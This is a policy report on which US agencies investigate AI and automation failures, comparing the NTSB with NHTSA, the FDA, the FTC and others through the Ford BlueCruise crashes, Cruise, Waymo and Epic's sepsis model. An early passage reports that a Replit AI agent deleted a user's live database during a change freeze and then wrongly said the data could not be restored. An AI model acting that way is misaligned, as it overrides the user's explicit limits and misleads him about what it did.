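# Who investigates AI failures that fall between regulators

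## What an accident investigator does, and which US agencies have a claim on AI failures

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails and causes harm in the United States, no single federal agency is responsible for finding out why. Several may investigate, depending on whether the failure involved a car, a medical device, a loan or a misleading advertisement, but each can examine only what its own law allows. After a plane crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not regulate airlines, must work out what happened and publish its findings.

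One small incident in July 2025 involved Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) from the company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted his live database during a freeze in which he had forbidden any changes, and its messages then wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized, promised an internal review and announced a firmer separation between test data and live data. The separation may well have been the right fix, but no agency had a duty to check the company's explanation or to ask whether other companies' agents could do the same. The Federal Trade Commission could have asked whether Replit had misled its customers, which is a different question from why the agent deleted the database.

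### Reporting, investigating, enforcing and suing

An airliner crash sets off four processes that people often confuse. Incident reporting comes first. Under the NTSB's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the aircraft's operator must file a report within ten days of an accident and preserve the wreckage and records. An incident report is only a notice, usually written by the company involved, that may start an investigation but cannot replace one.

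A safety investigation is meant to find out why an accident happened and help prevent another, not to assign blame. The NTSB's rules describe its inquiries as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties." An enforcement investigation determines whether someone broke a law or rule, and it may lead to a fine, a recall, an order or a lawsuit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, can run one on a crash that the NTSB is still investigating. The injured and the bereaved can also sue for damages. Each side in such a suit looks for evidence that helps its own case, and a settlement can end the search before anyone has publicly explained the accident.

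These processes share evidence, but a finding in one often doesn't settle the question in another. A company may have broken a rule that had nothing to do with the accident, and accidents can happen even when everyone followed the rules. The second possibility matters a good deal for AI, which has few specific rules. An enforcement agency that finds no violation can close the case without explaining the failure.

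### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it independent in 1974, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025). This separation lets the agency examine regulators too, and its tasks include evaluating the government bodies responsible for transportation safety.

The NTSB's central duty, under section 1131 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, is to establish "the facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of accidents. It must investigate every civil aircraft accident, and most railroad accidents that involve a death or substantial property damage, but on the roads it investigates only an accident "the Board selects."

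Most of the difference is due to the number of crashes. American police record around six million a year. The NTSB has about 400 employees, who handle about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 500 in all other modes together, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. For 2026 it planned to spend $10.8 million of its $145 million budget on highway safety. State and local police also routinely investigate crashes, and until 2024 the law said the Board was to select highway accidents "in cooperation with a State." Congress then changed the wording, so that a federal investigation now runs concurrently with any state one. Because the NTSB chooses which highway crashes to investigate, it can pick those that raise a new problem, as it did with two fatal crashes of Fords using partial driving automation, but the family of someone killed by a self-driving car has no right to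 an NTSB investigation.

A catch-all clause also lets the Board investigate "any other accident related to the transportation of individuals or property" if the accident is catastrophic, if it involves a recurring problem, or if an investigation would serve the purposes of the statute. This discretion is wide but limited to transportation, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's advice to a patient, no matter how many people the advice harms.

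Once the NTSB opens an investigation, its investigators may enter the accident site, copy records, take possession of wreckage and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can also subpoena documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the Board can sue in a federal district court under section 1113 of the U.S. Code, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. The threat of contempt is a stronger deterrent than the NTSB's own fines, which apply only to certain aviation violations and which the 2022 rules capped at $1,850. The NTSB alone decides how and when to test the evidence, so a manufacturer cannot take apart a suspect component first.

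The statute also gives an NTSB investigation priority over that of any other federal agency, except in marine cases. Other agencies may take part and must exchange information, but they have no say in deciding the cause. Priority passes to the Federal Bureau of Investigation if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, concludes that the accident may have been an intentional crime.

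The NTSB relies on the companies involved for technical knowledge. It designates an airline, an engine maker or a union as a "party," which then provides specialists. Only the FAA is entitled to party status. The NTSB admits others if they can supply useful expertise, and it excludes lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers. Party representatives must sign a form certifying that they are there to assist the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the NTSB its findings, and one that withholds information can lose its status.

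Working groups of investigators and party specialists gather the facts. The head of each group writes a factual report, the parties check its accuracy, and the NTSB puts it in a public docket. The parties may also submit their own proposed findings to the docket, but they take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. The Board members deliberate in a public meeting where no party may address them.

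The drawback of this arrangement is that the maker of a suspect part helps establish the facts about it. The NTSB accepts this because few outsiders know an engine as well as the engineers who designed it. An investigator of AI failures would face the same trade-off, and probably a worse one, because the developer often holds the only copy of the model and of the logs that record what it did.

An NTSB investigation ends with the Board's formal statement of the accident's probable cause or causes. The Board must publish its report online for free. If the report is not ready within two years, the Board must explain the delay to Congress and then report on progress every 90 days. It may disclose confidential business information when necessary to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause, but it must first give the company at least ten days' notice.

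The NTSB cannot order anyone to change anything. "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment," it tells recipients in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. By September 2024 it had issued 15,555 safety recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, and none was binding. Section 1135 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days. The Secretary may refuse a recommendation but must give reasons, and the recommendation and the answer are both public. The section does not require carmakers or software companies to answer. The agency's influence depends on publicity and the quality of its work, and the NTSB credits its recommendations with many safety features now standard in cars and aircraft.

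Congress also barred the use of any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages, under Section 1154 of the U.S. Code. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes one case, *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, in which a federal court in Washington State struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines the barred document as the report containing the Board's determinations, such as the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports are separate documents, and lawyers may use facts from an investigation in court. A company deciding how frankly its engineers should speak to investigators therefore has some protection, but the facts they disclose could still be used in a lawsuit.

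### Which agencies have a claim on an AI failure

No other agency in the table below exists mainly to explain accidents. For each agency, the table lists the law that sets its remit (the events and companies it has authority over), a few of the words that define the limits of that remit, and a kind of AI failure likely to fall outside it.

| Body | Law | Words that set the boundary | Likely to fall outside |
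|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 49 U.S.C. 1131 | A highway accident "the Board selects"; other accidents "related to the transportation of individuals or property" | Anything other than transportation |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 49 U.S.C. 30118 | "a defect related to motor vehicle safety" | A crash that points to no defect in the vehicle and no breach of a safety standard |
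| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 21 U.S.C. 321 | A device "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions," or in treatment or prevention | Some software that advises clinicians; general chatbots that people ask about symptoms |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | 15 U.S.C. 2052 | "any article, or component part thereof," for consumers' use | Software without a physical product, whose status as an "article" is unsettled |
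| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 15 U.S.C. 45 | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" | A harmful error without deception or unfairness; banks and airlines |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | 12 U.S.C. 5481 | "offering or providing a consumer financial product or service" | Market trading; most insurance |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 15 U.S.C. 78j, its main antifraud provision | "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" | Failures that touch no security, securities firm or investor |
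| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | 7 U.S.C. 2 | "contracts of sale of a commodity for future delivery," and swaps | Ordinary share trading; consumer loans |
| State attorneys general | State law; in California, Business and Professions Code 17200 | "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" | Conduct with no link to the state; areas where federal law overrides state law |

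Some of these boundaries depend on the kind of thing that failed (a vehicle, a device, an article) and others on the kind of conduct (deception, fraud). An agency has to fit an AI failure into one of these categories before it can ask why the system failed, and the category affects what the agency looks for. NHTSA will look for a defect and the FTC for a misleading claim. A few of the enforcers have broader powers. The CPSC may study accidents involving consumer products as it thinks necessary, and the FTC can order companies to answer questions for a general study of an industry. Both powers are discretionary, and neither requires the agency to explain a particular failure.

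An agency can have ample power to regulate a product and still have no duty to find out why it failed, which is why aviation has both an FAA and an NTSB. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is about the power to set rules for AI. It makes a respectable case that the existing agencies are enough, at least for now. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues point out that federal agencies already regulate virtually every sector in which companies will use AI. They argue that teaching an aviation expert about AI is easier than teaching an AI expert about aviation and every other industry, and that a new agency would take years to fund and staff. Their detailed study of the FAA broadly supports this, although it also found gaps in the agency's rules on software, testing and training.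 They concede that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency.

### Three kinds of gap

AI failures go unexplained for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

Some AI failures fall within no agency's remit. The deletion of Lemkin's database is a nearly pure example because it involved no vehicles, medical devices, physical products or securities, and probably no deception. Only a legislature can give an agency authority over such failures.

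In other cases an agency is responsible for the event but lacks the legal power, data or staff to explain it. The NTSB could investigate far more car crashes if it had more staff. Corrigan and colleagues expect two shortages to hamper agencies across the federal government: staff who understand AI, and accepted methods for testing whether an AI system is safe. The power to subpoena records is of little use to an agency if nobody on its staff can interpret them. Filling these gaps requires money, hiring or new powers, and a new agency would have to find the same scarce people.

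The last gap is the lack of a lead agency. Several agencies may each have authority over part of an event, but none has to put together a full account of it. Suppose a talking toy tells a child to do something dangerous. The CPSC has a claim on the toy itself, the FTC on its advertising, and a state attorney general on its sale to that state's residents. The developer of the language model inside may never have sold a toy. Each agency could do its job properly without establishing why the model gave that answer. In transportation, the NTSB's priority over other federal agencies addresses this problem. The other federal agencies in the table have no equivalent for AI failures. Some proposals in Congress for a new investigating body aim to fix this.

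### Five questions to ask of every case

The same questions apply to a car crash, a hospital alarm and a runaway AI agent. The NTSB is the benchmark, though even it does not comfortably meet the standard on every question.

1. Who has authority over the event? An agency that must investigate differs from one that merely may, as the contrast between aircraft and highway accidents shows.

2. Can the investigator compel evidence? A subpoena enforceable in court is the usual test. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that examined major computer intrusions until 2025, had none and relied on cooperation. For AI the evidence would include logs, internal test results and the exact version of the model, which a company that replaces its models every few months may no longer have unless someone orders it to keep them.

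3. Does the investigator have technical staff? The NTSB employs engineers, metallurgists and specialists in human performance. Even so, its workforce fell from 445 in the 2024 fiscal year to 412 in June 2025, through departures and a federal hiring freeze.

4. Is the investigator independent of both the company and the regulator? Congress made the NTSB "an independent establishment of the United States Government," in the words of the U.S. Code, and no other agency may insist on reviewing its testimony or budget request before Congress sees them. Its independence from the president is less secure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that President Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause, overturning a precedent of 91 years, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The law protects NTSB members from removal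 in much the same terms as it did FTC commissioners, so their protection is now doubtful. Trump had already removed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Vacancies matter as well. NTSB (2026) announced that its vice chairman, Michael Graham, would retire on October 2, a departure that would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived first, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*.

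5. Must the investigator publish the cause? A company's own summary does not meet this test, and neither does a press release about a fine or a confidential settlement. The NTSB has to publish a report on every accident it investigates, including those in which the regulator itself was at fault.

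## Driver-assistance and driverless car crashes

In 2024 the NTSB chose to investigate two highway crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial driving automation. Partial automation, also called Level 2, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. On February 24 a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped Honda at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later another Mach-E, traveling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, hit two stopped cars and killed both of their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

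In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB was able to reconstruct the final seconds of both crashes in detail largely because Ford had chosen to record data that no federal rule requires. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an internet forum.

### The last seconds before each crash

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, with software that keeps the car in its lane. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on highways that Ford has designated. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. A driver who looks away from the road for five continuous seconds gets a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond to the warnings, the car eventually slows down or stops. On the cars in these crashes, a glance at the road as short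 as 0.2 seconds could restart the five-second count.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph. Ford set the limit because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle respond to a stationary vehicle at any speed, but only when the radar and camera data together indicated a hazard with high confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night and highway speed.

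In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The road was straight and lit, and he had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen it in time and changed lanes. The Ford's software warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the software's count of the time he spent looking away, so it classified him as attentive and gave no further warning. The NTSB estimated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

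The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped in the center lane.

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, against a legal limit of 0.08. According to the monitoring system, she was looking through the windshield throughout the last five seconds. But the only picture it saved, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark object resembling a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

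To find out whether both records could be right, investigators put a test driver in another Mach-E, matched the position in the picture and had him look at a phone held above the wheel. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera sits too low to detect anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. The test exposed a weakness that applies to any driver of the same model, but it did not prove what the Philadelphia driver was doing. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the police could not download the phone's contents. The NTSB found that she was "likely" using the phone.

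The Ford's sensors detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but the software gave the detection a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires 5. Another car had swerved out of the way moments earlier, which probably shortened the time the Elantra was visible. The Ford's driver would have had a clear view for at most about five seconds at 71 mph, or nearly eight at the posted 45 mph. Ford sells a cruise control that follows speed limits and can be set to run up to 20 mph over them, but BlueCruise works without it. The NTSB inferred that the speed-limit feature was off in Philadelphia, because even at its most permissive setting it would have held the car to 65 mph.

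The Board named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It attributed that failure in San Antonio to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia to alcohol as well. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed control with BlueCruise.

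Putting the drivers first is fair on this evidence, though it leaves the more general question about the software partly open. The NTSB relied on Ford's statements about the technology and on published tests from the time, in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at no more than about 50 mph. It did not test whether a 2022 system could recognize a stationary car at night at 70 mph. From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new vehicles to avoid a stopped car at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to activate at up to about 90 mph. At 45 mph in Philadelphia, a car that met the standard would have had to stop in time.

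### How investigators got the data

Each Ford had several recorders, and the two cars did not preserve the same things.

| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, pedals and steering for the last 5 seconds | The same |
| Driver monitoring module | Gaze for the last 5 seconds and one picture of the driver | The same |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | Sensor detections for the last 2 seconds and low-resolution pictures of the road |
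| Continuous data sent to Ford | Ends 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Driver-alert data sent to Ford | Ends 6 seconds before the crash | Ends 23 seconds before the crash |

Federal rules prescribe the contents of only the first of these records. They cover the car's motion and restraints, but not what its sensors detected. Nor do they require a car to record whether partial automation was available or switched on, what warnings it gave, whether it blocked an attempt to switch it on, or whether any part of it had failed. In 2024 NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised its sampling rate, but added no data about automation. The European Union has required new models since July 2022 to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

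Local police removed and read the airbag modules, but the NTSB needed Ford, a party to both investigations, to get the data from the driver monitoring and BlueCruise modules. Ford's technicians extracted and decrypted it. For the monitoring module, they used a tool that is not for sale and worked with the system's supplier. The NTSB acknowledged that without that help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on when the cars crashed.

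Ford also suggested that the San Antonio record was missing because the car suddenly lost power. But police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so it still had some power. The NTSB never found out why the module had recorded nothing. As a result, nobody knows whether the car's sensors detected the Honda.

Even with its legal powers, the NTSB could not get all the evidence it sought. The San Antonio driver had a second phone with an internet-based number owned by Google. The NTSB sent several subpoena requests for the number's records, but Google had supplied none by the date of the report. The driver declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed, and the NTSB was unable to interview the Philadelphia driver. It relied on police interviews for both drivers' accounts and, in San Antonio, also on Ford's notes of a conversation with its own customer.

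### A reporting rule that depends on the company finding out

Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. For partial automation, they must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash involved a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle that had to be towed, or a "vulnerable road user" such as a pedestrian. At the time of the two BlueCruise crashes, companies had one day to report crashes involving a death, a hospital trip or a vulnerable road user, and five days to report the others. An amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025 gave companies five days in all cases.

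Under both versions, the reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, 2024, thirteen days after it happened, because the driver had written about it on a forum for Mach-E owners that Ford's staff monitor. Ford obtained the police report and notified NHTSA the next day. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, says in her *Opening Remarks* (2026) that the NTSB learned of the crash from NHTSA.

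A Pennsylvania state trooper investigating the Philadelphia crash contacted the NTSB on April 2 to ask whether it had experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB then called Ford, which had heard nothing about the crash for a month, and Ford filed its report. As far as the record shows, Ford met its deadlines in both cases. It is hard to say when the federal government would have learned that BlueCruise was involved in either crash if a driver had not posted and the trooper had not asked.

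The Philadelphia car placed an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the impact, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's other data programs covered BlueCruise but did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, because Ford had built those programs to evaluate the system's performance, not to find crashes.

Ford filed 35 crash reports with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB sorted them by how Ford had learned of each crash, and they show that little of its information came from its cars.

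| How Ford learned of the crash | July 2021 to May 2024 | June 2024 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 7 | 9 |
| Owner's complaint to NHTSA | 1 | 1 |
| Data sent by the car | 1 | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 | 0 |
| Ford's search of social media | 1 | 0 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 0 | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 18 |

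Even the two reports credited to the car's data are weak examples. One concerned a system that Ford was still developing, and the written description in the other indicates that the driver had told Ford about the crash.

Other companies' figures vary widely. Over the same four and a half years, nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 crashes each, eight reported between 10 and 31, one reported 60 and another 99. Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 percent of the total, and 83 percent of its reports came from data the car had sent.

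The large gap between Tesla and other carmakers in these numbers can't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous, though it may be. Tesla receives crash data from its cars and many of its competitors apparently do not, so companies that are better at detecting crashes look worse. Partial automation is also common outside Tesla. Among 2023 models from nine other large carmakers, 54 percent had lane centering, the feature that turns adaptive cruise control into a Level 2 system. The NTSB acknowledged that differences in sensors and performance might explain part of the gap, and concluded that the database "likely does not reflect the full extent" of such crashes.

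The database also lacks the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that Ford's customers had passed a billion miles during the fall. That is enough driving for a useful comparison with ordinary highway driving, but Ford's present crash count is not reliable enough to make one.

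### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB had asked for most of the missing data in 2017 because of the first fatal US crash involving partial automation. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, had crashed in Williston, Florida. Three of the resulting safety recommendations concerned data. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what investigators would need to know about an automated system after a crash (H-17-37). It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new cars, with the data readily available to both the NTSB and NHTSA (H-17-39). It also asked NHTSA to define a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and miles driven with the automation on (H-17-40).

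By 2020 neither the department nor NHTSA had begun what the NTSB considered appropriate action, and the NTSB marked all three recommendations as open with an unacceptable response. The Standing General Order met part of H-17-40 a year later. When NHTSA proposed changes to its rule on crash recorders in 2022, the NTSB urged it to add automation data, but NHTSA did not. In the fall of 2024 NHTSA put a first step toward requiring that data on its regulatory agenda, then removed it in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed the three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded," nearly nine years after making them.

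In the meantime the Board had investigated three more Tesla crashes, in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and in Delray Beach, Florida, and found that the driver in each had relied too much on the automation. Its recommendations had more effect on some manufacturers than on the government. In 2017 it had asked six carmakers to prevent drivers from using these systems in conditions they were not built for (H-17-41) and to find a better way to check attention than sensing a hand on the wheel (H-17-42). By 2026 it considered five of the six responses to H-17-42 acceptable. Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017 and received neither recommendation, but its BlueCruise system came with a driver-monitoring camera and allowed hands-free driving only on designated highways. The Board gave Ford credit for both.

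The government's record is somewhat better on driver monitoring than on data. After the Mountain View crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, an engineering standards body, and then to make them mandatory (H-20-3 and H-20-4). NHTSA has issued no standard, but the NTSB closed both recommendations as acceptable because NHTSA kept up its research. SAE never answered the NTSB's request to it (H-20-7). In 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to write standards without SAE.

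The BlueCruise report replaced the old recommendations with six new ones. It asks the Department of Transportation for comprehensive guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what a system can handle (H-26-1). It asks NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting criteria (H-26-2) and record data about the automation (H-26-3). H-26-3 is a narrower version of the old demand, and its status was "Open—Unacceptable Response" from the start. The report also asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring that can detect repeated short glances away and a phone held in the line of sight (H-26-4).

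The last two recommendations went to Ford. Under H-26-5, Ford would make the same improvements to its monitoring in new cars. Under H-26-6, it would keep emergency braking, which drivers can currently switch off, on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and would set tighter limits on speeding.

If NHTSA adopted H-26-2 and H-26-3, the company would learn of a crash like the one in San Antonio within minutes or hours, and the car would have to record whether the automation was on and what warnings it had given. Neither measure would give investigators the tools to decrypt the data themselves, which was a central difficulty in the San Antonio case, although the earlier H-17-39 did include a request for access.

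On the day of the Board's meeting, Ford noted that one of the two Ford drivers had been drinking and promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration," Shepardson reported for Reuters. Homendy said at the meeting that the fatal crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations. In letters dated April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked the department, NHTSA and Ford to describe their plans within 90 days, and warned Ford that it would treat any answer marked confidential as no answer. Ford, unlike the Secretary of Transportation, has no legal duty to reply.

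Legislation does not guarantee quick action either. In 2021 Congress required NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 that would put technology to prevent drunk driving in all new passenger cars. NHTSA missed the deadline and still had not announced when it would propose a rule when the NTSB issued its BlueCruise report.

### NHTSA's own investigation of BlueCruise

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on April 25, 2024, after receiving Ford's reports of the two fatal crashes. In January 2025 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more advanced stage, which covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. This is an enforcement investigation and may lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) describes the "alleged defect" as "failure of the subject system to avoid or mitigate a crash" with something ahead of the vehicle. The drivers' drinking and phone use matter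 less to whether the system has this defect than they did to the NTSB's finding of probable cause.

NHTSA also looked at more incidents than the NTSB had. It collected 32 crash reports and 2,004 reports without a crash from Ford, owners and the Standing General Order, including reports on other Ford models with similar technology. Among the crashes, NHTSA found four more in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of these involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise. Many of the other reports describe near misses. Owners wrote that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to slow for a stopped or slow car and that they had to brake hard, or that emergency braking had activated. The owners' reports make it harder to believe that the two fatal crashes were a coincidence of distracted drivers and badly placed cars, although the reports are allegations and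 NHTSA did not inspect each car.

NHTSA can demand a wide range of information. In June 2025, it asked Ford for the miles driven with BlueCruise on, the software logic for classifying hazards, and Ford's research on how quickly drivers can take over and whether customers understand the system. The NTSB's report contains Ford's explanation for limiting braking at certain speeds, but NHTSA also asked for the internal documents, including drafts and emails, that would show how Ford made that decision.

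At the end of March 2026, NHTSA told Reuters that it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending, more than two years after the first crash. No statute requires NHTSA to end a defect case with a finding of probable cause. It can close the case without a recall if it decides that a system that does not respond to stationary cars at highway speed is acceptable because the driver is supposed to be watching.

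### What Cruise told four authorities

The Standing General Order also relies on companies to report fully what happened. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

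The next day, Cruise met with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired to review its conduct, reported that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

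Cruise told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, about the crash by phone on October 3, but again did not mention the dragging. The commission received the full video on October 19, after requesting information. In June 2024 it approved a penalty of $112,500.

NHTSA got some of its information through the Standing General Order, and Cruise's first written reports also left out the dragging. In a September 2024 settlement, the company agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision for at least two years. It had already recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. Federal prosecutors treated the omission as a crime, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

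The DMV's suspension did the most damage to Cruise's business, and it came within about three weeks of the crash. The fines were mainly for what the company had told officials. None of the four authorities was required to explain publicly why the software had moved the car, and the NTSB did not investigate. The most detailed public technical explanation came from Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for Cruise. That explanation may be sound. In the BlueCruise cases, the NTSB also depended on the manufacturer for data, but it analyzed the data and tested the camera itself.

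### Waymo and the school buses

In 2025, cars operated by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Both federal agencies took up the problem. NHTSA opened a defect investigation that October, after news coverage of a case in Atlanta. The Standing General Order was little help because it covers crashes, and these were near misses. In Austin, Texas, much of the evidence came from cameras on the school district's buses.

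Waymo recalled the cars and, according to NHTSA, finished updating the software on all of them on November 17, 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date, so in 2026 the agency opened a second inquiry, called a recall query, to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents.

The NTSB began a safety investigation of the Austin incidents in January 2026. NHTSA is also looking for causes, so the work is less clearly divided than it is for a plane crash. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can press Waymo for another recall and order one if it finds a defect.

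## Hospital software that warns, advises or prescribes

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan showed that the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using, missed about two thirds of patients with sepsis. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, had released the model in 2018. No agency had required anyone to test it on a working hospital's patients, and none discovered the problem.

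Sepsis is organ failure that results from the body's abnormal response to an infection. Early symptoms such as fever and a fast heart rate can resemble other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* states that mortality increases 4 percent for each hour of delay in treatment. Epic's model uses the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert if the score passes a threshold.

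### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened to 27,697 patients during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays.

The Michigan researchers measured accuracy mainly by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

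With the alert threshold set at 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent) and raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. On a ward of 100 such patients, about seven would develop sepsis. The staff would get alerts for only about two of them and no alert for the other five. They would also have to check about 16 patients who triggered alerts but did not have sepsis.

Doctors had often recognized the sepsis anyway. In just 183 cases, or 7 percent, the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Alerts are most useful in such cases. The study did not establish whether any patient died because the model failed to warn.

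The researchers could run this test because they worked at a hospital that used the model, so they had its scores and the patients' outcomes. An outside agency would have had to get this data from a hospital or from Epic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had developed and validated the proprietary model on 405,000 patient encounters, but that the researchers were concerned about its opacity. Other hospitals could have run the same test on their own patients, but health systems commonly adopt such tools without one.

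### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before it turns the model on. It also said that its customers could see the formula. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but called its definition, which relied on billing codes, "imprecise." The Michigan team had used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and from Medicare. Singh's objection is strong because a hospital needs to know when a patient becomes ill, which a billing code does not show. But no public body was responsible for choosing a definition and testing the model against it.

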